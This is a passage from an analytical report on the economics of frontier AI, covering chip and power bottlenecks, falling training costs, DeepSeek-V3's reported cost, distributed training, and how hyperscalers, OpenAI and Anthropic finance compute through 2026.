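Buyers in the US face six-year waits for turbines, and no change in the law would immediately produce more of them, so climate commitments, permits and regulation alone can't explain the barriers there, as Aschenbrenner claimed. Local politics does matter, though. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and the Michigan site faces local opposition. Plans also change for commercial reasons. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene that would have brought the site to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over the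 900 megawatts next door. In such cases the data centre still gets built, but the published plan doesn't reliably show who will use it.

Chips are harder to substitute. In 2024 Epoch AI and Aschenbrenner both named high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, as the main bottlenecks in production. Bernstein expected the price of memory per gigabyte to more than triple by 2027, which suggests that memory is still scarce. Ordinary chip factories had more room to expand, but Aschenbrenner estimated that making hundreds of millions of AI chips a year would take dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each.

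Total chip production also limits how long the leading developers can keep growing at their current pace. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the latest year, so OpenAI's share of the total rose. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If all three kept quadrupling while the total grew 2.6-fold a year, they would be using every AI chip in the world by about 2029, so their growth has to slow before then unless production speeds up.

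Training runs can't keep getting longer either, because a run that lasts more than a year would finish with outdated methods. Epoch AI found that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 and suggested that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stopped getting longer.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80% reliability would be seven years. These dates depend on the assumption that computing power, not researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. If AI can do much of that research with the chips already available, it could keep improving quickly even as compute growth slows.

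## How the cost of a given capability falls

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A dollar bought more computation by then, and better methods needed less of it. The two gains multiply:

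cost after t years = cost today ÷ (h × a)^t

Each year, computation per dollar grows by a factor *h*, and better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor *a*. The evidence suggests that *h* is about 1.4 to 1.5. Estimates of *a* vary from below 2 to above 10.

### More computation per dollar

Chip speeds have grown faster than chip prices. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years up to 2025, while release prices doubled about every five years. These rates imply that speed per dollar grew about 41% a year.

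Epoch AI's figures are slightly higher. It calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. Epoch AI also finds that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, though in spurts as buyers moved to each new generation.

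Memory speed has improved much more slowly, doubling only about every 3.3 years, and memory speed per dollar has risen about 7% a year. Memory speed often limits how fast reinforcement learning runs, so that stage probably benefits less from better chips than pre-training does.

Developers who rent chips have recently missed out on these gains, because in a shortage the chips' owners keep most of the benefit of cheaper computation. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40%. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median posted price for cards of the H100's generation rising from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For the newest cards it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, although the mix of cards and providers changed over that period.

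### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most cited estimate for language models. It takes 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on the same collections of text, and fits a scaling law in which each parameter and each word of training data counts for a little more every year. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

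The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which is false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a critic who says that correcting for this could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower. The upper end of the confidence interval rises to 64 with updated data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability by test scores instead of text prediction. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

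C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much a model gains from extra compute when the training recipe stays the same. A rise in b over time then counts as algorithmic progress. The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold a year. But the estimate of k rests on only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama. Using Llama 2 gives fourfold progress a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

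After reviewing such studies, the Epoch AI article guessed that a is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50, though it said the guess might change from day to day. The estimate includes gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training, which most studies capture poorly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI could keep accelerating AI research without any more chips. Uncertainty about this rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in its answer.

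### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the roughly 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without each improvement. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold saving over an LSTM, the type of language model common before 2017, but when the improvements were used together the saving was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

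Much of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times the compute of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to typical compute budgets for notable models in 2023, they estimated that all the improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that reduction came from the move to transformers and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022.

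For a developer with a tiny budget, the same decade of research may have produced only about a 20-fold saving, less than hardware progress delivered. The past rate is also a weak guide to the future, since everyone already uses transformers. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of increasingly large modern models appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with an ordinary transformer.

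These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used at least 100,000 times less compute than the 2023 models. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. It considers the extreme case, in which a small developer gains nothing from a better algorithm until it buys enough chips to exploit it.

Data may matter more than algorithms at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and data together improved on the 2019 pair by 1.57-fold a year. This is best read as a low estimate for frontier models, because the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP and the tests covered fairly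 easy skills. Patel and Han add that many recipe changes were valuable because they kept very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment cannot measure.

### A $1 billion capability, three years on

Suppose the final training run for some capability costs $1 billion today. The low case uses Patel and Han's rate for algorithms and data, the middle case uses a rate close to the 2024 estimate, and the high case uses the guess of tenfold a year.

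| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in computation per dollar (h) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Yearly gain from algorithms and data (a) | 1.6 | 3 | 10 |
| Cost after one year | $450 million | $240 million | $67 million |
| Cost after two years | $200 million | $57 million | $4.4 million |
| Cost after three years | $90 million | $13 million | $0.3 million |

After three years the low and high cases differ by a factor of 300, so the formula alone cannot show whether a university could afford the run or only a large company could. Even in the low case, the cost has fallen by more than 90%.

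The same arithmetic applies to capabilities that nobody has reached yet. A capability that would cost $1 trillion to train with today's methods would, at the middle rate, cost about $57 billion in two years. The caveat about scale matters more here, because some savings may appear only in runs larger than any so far.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, is the best-known case of cheap training. In its technical report, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and priced them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

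2,788,000 × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek said in the same report that this leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and hardware purchases. The run used 2,048 chips, which would cost about $70 million at $35,000 each, the price assumed earlier for an H100 with its share of servers and network.

At MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI, total R&D compute cost between four and ten times as much as the final training runs. The same multiples would put the R&D compute behind V3 at roughly $25 million to $60 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, many of them weaker versions made for the Chinese market, and about $1.6 billion worth of servers. This outside estimate covers everything the group owned, while the $5.6 million covers rent for a single training run, so both could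 be right. Together they suggest that a well-funded company trained V3 cheaply.

Later Chinese figures need the same care. DeepSeek reported in a September 2025 *Nature* paper that the extra training that turned V3 into its reasoning model, R1, cost $294,000. MiniMax reported about $535,000 for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model. Neither figure includes the cost of training the base model. Press reports gave $4.6 million for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which the company called unofficial. The stock market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai are more informative because they cover whole companies. Their yearly budgets for R&D compute were about 25 and 39 times the $5.6 million reported for V3, but only 3% to 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

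V3 also gives a rough check on the rates in the table. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, would have cost about $80 million to train at cloud prices. V3 cost one-fourteenth of that and scores higher on most standard tests:

(80 ÷ 5.6)^(12 ÷ 21) ≈ 4.6 times cheaper per year

This is close to the middle case. V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's total, which implies that the compute needed fell 2.8-fold a year. The real rate could be higher, because V3 is the better model. It could be lower if V3's training data included text written by stronger models, because DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of training those models.

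### Whether cheaper training closes the gap

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance each year, for every developer, rich or poor. In their example, a large investor is the first to train a model with some new ability, a mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford to do the same. By then the large investor has models with newer abilities that nobody else's models have.

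The access effect makes it harder for governments to control dangerous models by monitoring large clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would have to keep lowering the cluster size at which monitoring starts. The approach would probably fail altogether if a single consumer GPU became enough to train such a model.

Pilz and colleagues allow for cases in which followers do catch up. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget has bought almost nothing there since. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models in general are heading for something similar. They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). Since error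 falls as a power of compute, the gap in error after t years is:

gap = A × [(1.4 × 2.8)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.6)^t × C₀]^(−α)

C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, and A and α come from a scaling law. With their values, the gap peaks at about 0.2 after 3.3 years. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because the leader has less and less error left to remove. By the twentieth year the leader would have to spend more than $100 trillion, so nobody will sustain that growth for twenty years. But the gap in error keeps closing even if the leader's spending stops growing.

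Whether a small gap in error matters depends on the task, as three of the same researchers acknowledge in a follow-up. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that rich and poor developers converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, they converge only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The length of task that a model can complete grows much faster than that. If a model fails at each step with probability ε, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is:

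n ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 in a row, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 690. The two score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can handle tasks about ten times as long, which matters to someone who wants to hand over a week's work.

The gap also widens when measured in time. Take the middle rate of 4.2-fold a year for falling costs, and Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold a year for the growth of frontier training costs. The leader's effective compute then grows 14.7-fold a year and that of a developer on a fixed budget 4.2-fold. If they start level, the fixed-budget developer's lag after t years is:

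lag = t × (1 − ln 4.2 ÷ ln 14.7) ≈ 0.47 × t

It falls almost half a year further behind every year, even while the difference in error shrinks.

Both effects that Pilz and colleagues describe were visible in 2026. When GPUs ran short that spring, SemiAnalysis attributed the shortage partly to soaring use of open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5, and partly to demand for Anthropic's newest model and coding tool. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. Evidently many customers were satisfied with cheaper models, while many others paid a premium for the best. Frontier models also kept improving, with the length of task they can complete doubling every four to seven months, according to METR figures reported by Tadepalli.

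The stronger claim in *Meek Models*, that money will stop buying a large advantage, has less support. The paper found that cheap-to-use models were rapidly catching up with the best, but the price of using a model differs from the cost of training one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the algorithmic part of that fall to distillation. When *Meek Models* examined training, using model size as a stand-in for compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and the paper called the data inconclusive. Chinese companies now follow the leaders closely, but they spend hundreds of millions of dollars and keep increasing their budgets, so their progress doesn't settle the question either.

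Both sides also simplify by assuming, at least at first, that everyone has the same algorithms. If leaders keep their best methods secret, costs fall more slowly for everyone else. Fogelson and colleagues note that if some progress is shared, convergence on limited measures would still come eventually, but it could take much longer.

### Training spread over many small sites

Cheaper training still requires connecting the chips. In ordinary training, every chip exchanges results with the others at every step, and home or office internet connections are far too slow for this. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the communication by letting each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their changes and continue from the shared result. In the original experiments, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training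 while communicating 500 times less.

The largest publicly documented run of this kind appears to be Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet and whose organisers published the results in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's compute and a thousandth of Grok 4's. At V3's cost per operation, it would come to less than $1 million.

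Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the compute used in training runs on volunteers' hardware was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, the volunteer runs would catch up in about five years, but they would then need more than a million times as much compute as Covenant-72B used. Better chips would supply only a small part of that increase, so most of it would have to come from people contributing far more hardware.

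Spreading a training run over many sites does not reduce the total computation, and slow connections usually add some waste. Someone still has to buy the chips, but many owners could pool chips they already have, so that no single company has to finance a giant cluster.

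## Who supplies the capital, and on what terms

For now, a few technology companies pay for most of the giant clusters. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

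Results for the third quarter of 2026 fit that projection. The capex figures and company forecasts below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and most of the free cash flow figures come from Yicai, a Chinese business news service. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Capex forecast for 2026 |
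|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | −26.1 | 720–740 |

Oracle would have to spend at least $60 billion for the total to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's $800 billion. Part of the shortfall comes from Alphabet paying a European fine and stocking up on TPU chips to sell, rather than from building data centres. Over the past twelve months the four companies still had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. According to Yicai, the rating agency S&P expects six hyperscalers, including SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by about 2029.

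### The price of everything announced

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. His March draft gives figures of about 2.4% of GDP for railways between 1865 and 1890, 1.6% for the interstate highways and 0.8% for the telecoms boom around 2000.

Most of the total is a simple multiplication:

183 GW completed by 2032 × $41 billion ≈ $7.5 trillion

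The other $2.8 trillion is money that builders would spend by 2032 on a further 118 gigawatts due to open later. The estimate assumes that companies build what they have planned, at roughly today's cost per gigawatt. That is a strong assumption, because in March only about 36 gigawatts, a fifth of the 183, were under construction in the US, and turbines and memory chips were already scarce. However, the estimate also allows little for replacement chips, which a site that opens in 2026 may need by 2031 and which would raise the total. The $10.3 trillion is best read as the price of the announced plans, and is probably too high as a forecast.

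### From profits to chip-backed loans

The cheapest source of capital for a hyperscaler is its own profit. Meta's operations brought in about $32.8 billion in the third quarter, slightly less than the company spent on capital assets. Companies this large can cover a gap by selling bonds or shares. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026).

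Leasing lets a hyperscaler avoid the purchase. A property developer borrows to build the data centre, and the hyperscaler signs a long lease that the developer can show to its lenders. What the lenders are really relying on is the tenant's credit rating. Moody's, another rating agency, counted about $970 billion of hyperscaler lease commitments, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, and $660 billion of that did not appear on the companies' balance sheets. Capex figures therefore understate what these companies have promised to pay. Alphabet alone has $152 billion of obligations that are mostly leases yet to begin, plus $924 billion of future purchase commitments. (Adding those purchases to capex forecasts would count some money twice, since many of them will become capex later.)

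In a joint venture, a hyperscaler and an investment fund own the site together, usually through a special-purpose company that owns only that project and borrows against it. If the project fails, the lenders can seize the site but can't pursue the partners' other property unless a partner has given a guarantee. The company can take on far more debt than a hyperscaler would want on its own books. Van Nieuwerburgh puts borrowing on data centre buildings and power infrastructure at 70% to 80% of their value in many cases.

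Much of this debt is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Nobody has a reliable total, but an analysis from Chicago Booth uses an estimate of about $200 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh quotes a Morgan Stanley projection that private credit would supply about $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers' extra computing would cost from 2025 to 2028. Morgan Stanley expected outside investors to provide more than half of that $2.9 trillion.

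Some lenders accept the chips as security. Specialist compute providers, which mainly rent out GPUs, have borrowed about $35 billion this way, by Chicago Booth's count, and xAI's leaseback of its GPUs is similar. Van Nieuwerburgh compares the practice with aircraft leasing, but chips age much faster than aircraft. If a lender advances 70% of the price of some chips and the borrower repays it in equal parts over five years, the borrower still owes 42% of the original price after two years. At the historical rate of depreciation that Cottier and colleagues used, the chips would then be worth about 52% of that price, enough to cover the debt. If newer chips cut their value by 40% a year, they would be worth only 36%, and a lender who seized them would lose money.

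Nvidia has taken on some of that risk. In September 2025 it signed a $6.3 billion deal to buy any data centre capacity that CoreWeave, a compute provider, cannot sell to other customers through early 2032. This guarantee helps CoreWeave borrow to buy more Nvidia chips. If demand slumped, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and also have to pay for CoreWeave's unsold capacity.

### Hyperion, the worked example

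Meta is building Hyperion, a campus of about 2 gigawatts in Louisiana. Meta first owned all of it, then sold 80% to funds run by Blue Owl, a private-credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, raised $27 billion of debt in October 2025. findvalue23 explains in *Study* that Beignet owns a second company, Laidley, which will own the finished campus.

The debt comes to about 90% of the project's $30 billion value. Meta's own debt was 25% of its capital at book value. Even so, S&P rated Beignet's bonds A+, only one notch below Meta, because almost every risk in the project leads back to Meta:

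| Event | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Construction costs exceed 105% of the budget | Meta |
| Construction finishes late | Meta pays full rent from June 2029 anyway and gets the money back gradually as credits |
| Meta leaves early and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum | Meta pays the difference |
| The site is worth little when the last lease ends in 2049 | The owners, so mostly Blue Owl's funds |
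| Meta itself cannot pay | The owners first, then the bondholders |

The guarantee in the third row is the unusual part. Meta has signed a four-year lease, not a twenty-year one. It has options to extend four times, but MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?* notes that it has no duty to do so. Bondholders who wait until 2049 for their money would not accept that alone, so Meta also promised that, if it leaves during the first 16 years, it will make up any shortfall between the sale price and an agreed minimum. If the minimum were $16 billion and the campus sold for $10 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion. Blue Owl's equity is also protected by what the Wall Street Journal's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* describes as a "debt-like guarantee" from Meta if the partnership falls apart.

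The Hyperion deal almost certainly doesn't include the chips. At $30 billion for 2 gigawatts, the campus costs $15 billion per gigawatt, close to the $13 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh allows for buildings and power works. Filling it with computing equipment would cost another $56 billion at his prices. Meta presumably buys that equipment itself, in which case it bears the whole loss if the chips lose value early. Outside investors have financed the buildings and power works, which last longest, and left the riskiest part to Meta, the richest company involved.

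Beignet's bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid on its own unsecured bonds. Over the life of the bonds, the difference adds more than $5 billion of interest, which Meta covers through its rent. In return, Meta can leave if its needs change, and US accounting rules let it keep both the future rents and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta will have to bear one of these two obligations, because at each renewal date it either takes on more rent or triggers the guarantee.

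He also argues that Meta gains far more than it pays, because investors value it as a fast-growing software company rather than a builder of warehouses. Meta gets this benefit only while investors look mainly at the reported figures, and there is some sign that they do. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta's shares fell in October, after otherwise strong results, when its free cash flow turned negative. Meta also holds 20% of a second project, in Texas. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of the two sites at $41 billion.

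### How OpenAI and Anthropic get their compute

When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his March draft, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating. Lenders would not have financed a project like Hyperion for either company alone. He writes that the two are "effectively renting" the hyperscalers' balance sheets. A developer promises to pay a cloud company for years of computing, and the cloud company, which has better credit, raises the money to build.

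AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracks such contracts at face value. In November it counted $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. Oracle's share, about $300 billion, comes entirely from OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 30 banks lent to one OpenAI and Oracle project. Those banks therefore depend indirectly on OpenAI's future sales.

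Suppliers also invest in their customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its non-voting shares are held mainly by "strategic business partners". OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025, summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, include $34 billion of costs, close to half of it paid to Microsoft, which is also a major shareholder. Critics call this circular, because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales. The deals still deliver computing power, and both sides may gain if the supplier has spare cash that the customer lacks. But the supplier's sales growth is then weaker evidence of demand from the wider economy, and if the customer fails, the supplier loses its stake and its biggest buyer at once.

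The rest comes from selling shares, in amounts that no start-up had raised before. The table's figures for OpenAI come from press reports, and those for Anthropic come mostly from the company's filing.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $10 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $11.6 billion (second quarter of 2026) |
| Operating result | Loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 | Adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, first half of 2026 |
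| Large private round in 2026 | $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion | $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion |
| Public share sale | Postponed until 2027 | $81.3 billion in November 2026 |
| Signed compute contracts | $730 billion | $672 billion |
| Part it cannot cancel | Not disclosed | $442 billion |

Your AI Reference (2026) covers the private rounds. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising more money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that the company's sales had almost tripled in a year, but its adjusted losses had widened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized sales were the same at the end of November as two months earlier,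 and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its plan.

Anthropic's accounts look healthier. It took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out employees' share awards and most of an $80 billion accounting loss, which arose because notes that convert into its shares had become more valuable. The second omission seems fair, since no cash left the company.

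Totals for Anthropic's commitments range from Tully's $630 billion to the $900.9 billion in its November filing, mainly because sources include different contracts. Both companies have committed to spend roughly fifteen years of revenue at their recent sales rates, so the contracts make sense only if sales keep growing for a long time.

### Whether renting opens the door

Anthropic is the best evidence that a frontier developer does not need to own a cluster. It reached the frontier on other companies' hardware, and in the first half of 2026, when its compute bill was $8.9 billion, it spent only $482 million on capital assets. By Mowshowitz's reading, it had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion. Smaller companies also rent, as Reflection does from SpaceX. If start-ups had to buy their first clusters, far fewer would get as far as training a large model.

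About 70% of Anthropic's commitments by value are non-cancellable, so it must pay even for computing it doesn't use, though it can end the big cloud deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice. Its non-cancellable commitments total $442 billion, about forty times the roughly $10.8 billion of future business its customers had contracted for in June.

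Suppliers accept such promises from a company with over $100 billion in the bank and fast-growing sales, but they have little reason to accept them from a newcomer, at least while they can sell everything they build. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the contract value that AIStockWire tracks. Their share of the whole market is surely lower, because the tracker omits small and undisclosed contracts, but the figure gives an idea of which buyers suppliers serve first.

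Anthropic has also begun to buy chips for some sites that other companies operate. Tully puts chips and related equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost, so buying them takes far more capital than Anthropic needed before. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. Anthropic is the most successful company that rents its data centres, so its decision to buy chips suggests that owning has advantages over renting.

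On balance, renting has cut the cash a developer needs at the start, but it has done little to widen the group that can get a frontier-sized cluster. A newcomer that rents has to persuade a supplier that it will still be paying in 2032, which may be just as hard for a company without revenue as finding $50 billion for hardware.

### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Financing showed signs of strain in the spring. Powerloom's *The First Fissures* described Blue Owl struggling to find lenders for AI infrastructure, and investors resisting the price when banks tried to resell $38 billion of debt for an Oracle campus. Oracle then announced that it would raise $50 billion by selling shares and bonds. Sentiment had improved by summer. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reported that large bond sales on the Hyperion model had pushed back the date when many data centre loans fall due together,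 though chips were still losing value faster than their leases ran out.

On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, losing about $500 billion in market value in the company's worst trading day ever. The reasons included its cash flow and slower growth in its search business. A week later the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% in a day, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed that fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible political limits on data centres.

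Investors' unease about AI first affected companies that wanted to sell shares. Anthropic's was the only technology listing left on the autumn calendar, according to KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026), and it was priced lower than the company had hoped. In late October, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion and proceeds of about $100 billion. By 6 November, investors were disputing even $1.5 trillion, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reported, and five days later the target was $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's slowing growth accounts for some of the fall. The company still raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

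The lower price changed how much of the company Anthropic had to give up. Very roughly:

At $1.9 trillion: $81.3 billion ÷ $1.9 trillion ≈ 4.3%

At $1.4 trillion: $81.3 billion ÷ $1.4 trillion ≈ 5.8%

Giving up an extra 1.5% of the company is a modest concession for the money raised. Anthropic's shares then closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The sell-off was an inconvenience for a company that investors want to own, but it may have been worse for the companies that dropped off the IPO calendar.

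Construction plans have changed less than share prices. Microsoft was the only one of the four hyperscalers to cut its 2026 forecast in October. It cut the forecast by $5 billion and blamed outside builders who were late with new capacity. Those forecasts came before the worst of the fall in share prices, though, and companies usually finish a half-built campus whatever the stock market does. Any effect on new projects would appear in 2027 and later.

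More expensive financing would not by itself stop construction. Under the yearly-charge formula used earlier, a gigawatt site costs about $9.1 billion a year if investors want a 6% return and about $10.8 billion if they want 12%. The increase is only 18% because chips wear out so fast that most of the charge goes toward repaying their price. A developer with eager customers could absorb that increase, but it could not keep building if lenders turned it down at any interest rate, as they tend to do with weak borrowers in a slump.

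OpenAI is more exposed to such a refusal than Anthropic because it is losing money and has to keep finding investors. Anthropic should have around $200 billion from its reserves and the new shares, nearly three times the $70.7 billion of obligations due within a year.

A long slump might help newcomers for a while. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that railway and telecoms booms often ended in financial trouble when demand disappointed. Much of what they built outlasted its first owners, and later users got it cheaply. Idle GPUs would also rent cheaply, so a small developer could train a larger model than it can afford today. But a GPU is close to scrap after five years, while a railway can run for decades, so the bargain would not last long unless someone paid for new chips.

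## What proprietary know-how consists of, and what it is worth

A company that has paid for a cluster still has to know what to run on it. In March 2025 Dario Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking the US government to help protect them from Chinese spies, so he had a reason to quote a high figure. The arithmetic still supports his figure, but most know-how takes more than a few lines to write down and is harder to steal.

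### Four kinds of know-how

A training recipe covers the design of the model, the order of the training stages and many numerical settings. Some of it is very compact. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter and far below the 20 or so that Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the better ratio before Google DeepMind published it, according to Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected scaling law gives a rough value for the secret:

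GPT-3's reducible error: 482.01 ÷ (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ (3 × 10¹¹)^0.3658 ≈ 0.191

Compute GPT-3 used: 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Compute for the same error at the best balance: 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP

A developer who knew the right ratio of training data to model size could have matched GPT-3 with about 40% less compute. An employee could take that knowledge to a new job without copying any files. Other parts of a recipe take longer to explain but still fit in a paper. DeepSeek, for example, has published a design that reduces the memory a model needs for long inputs.

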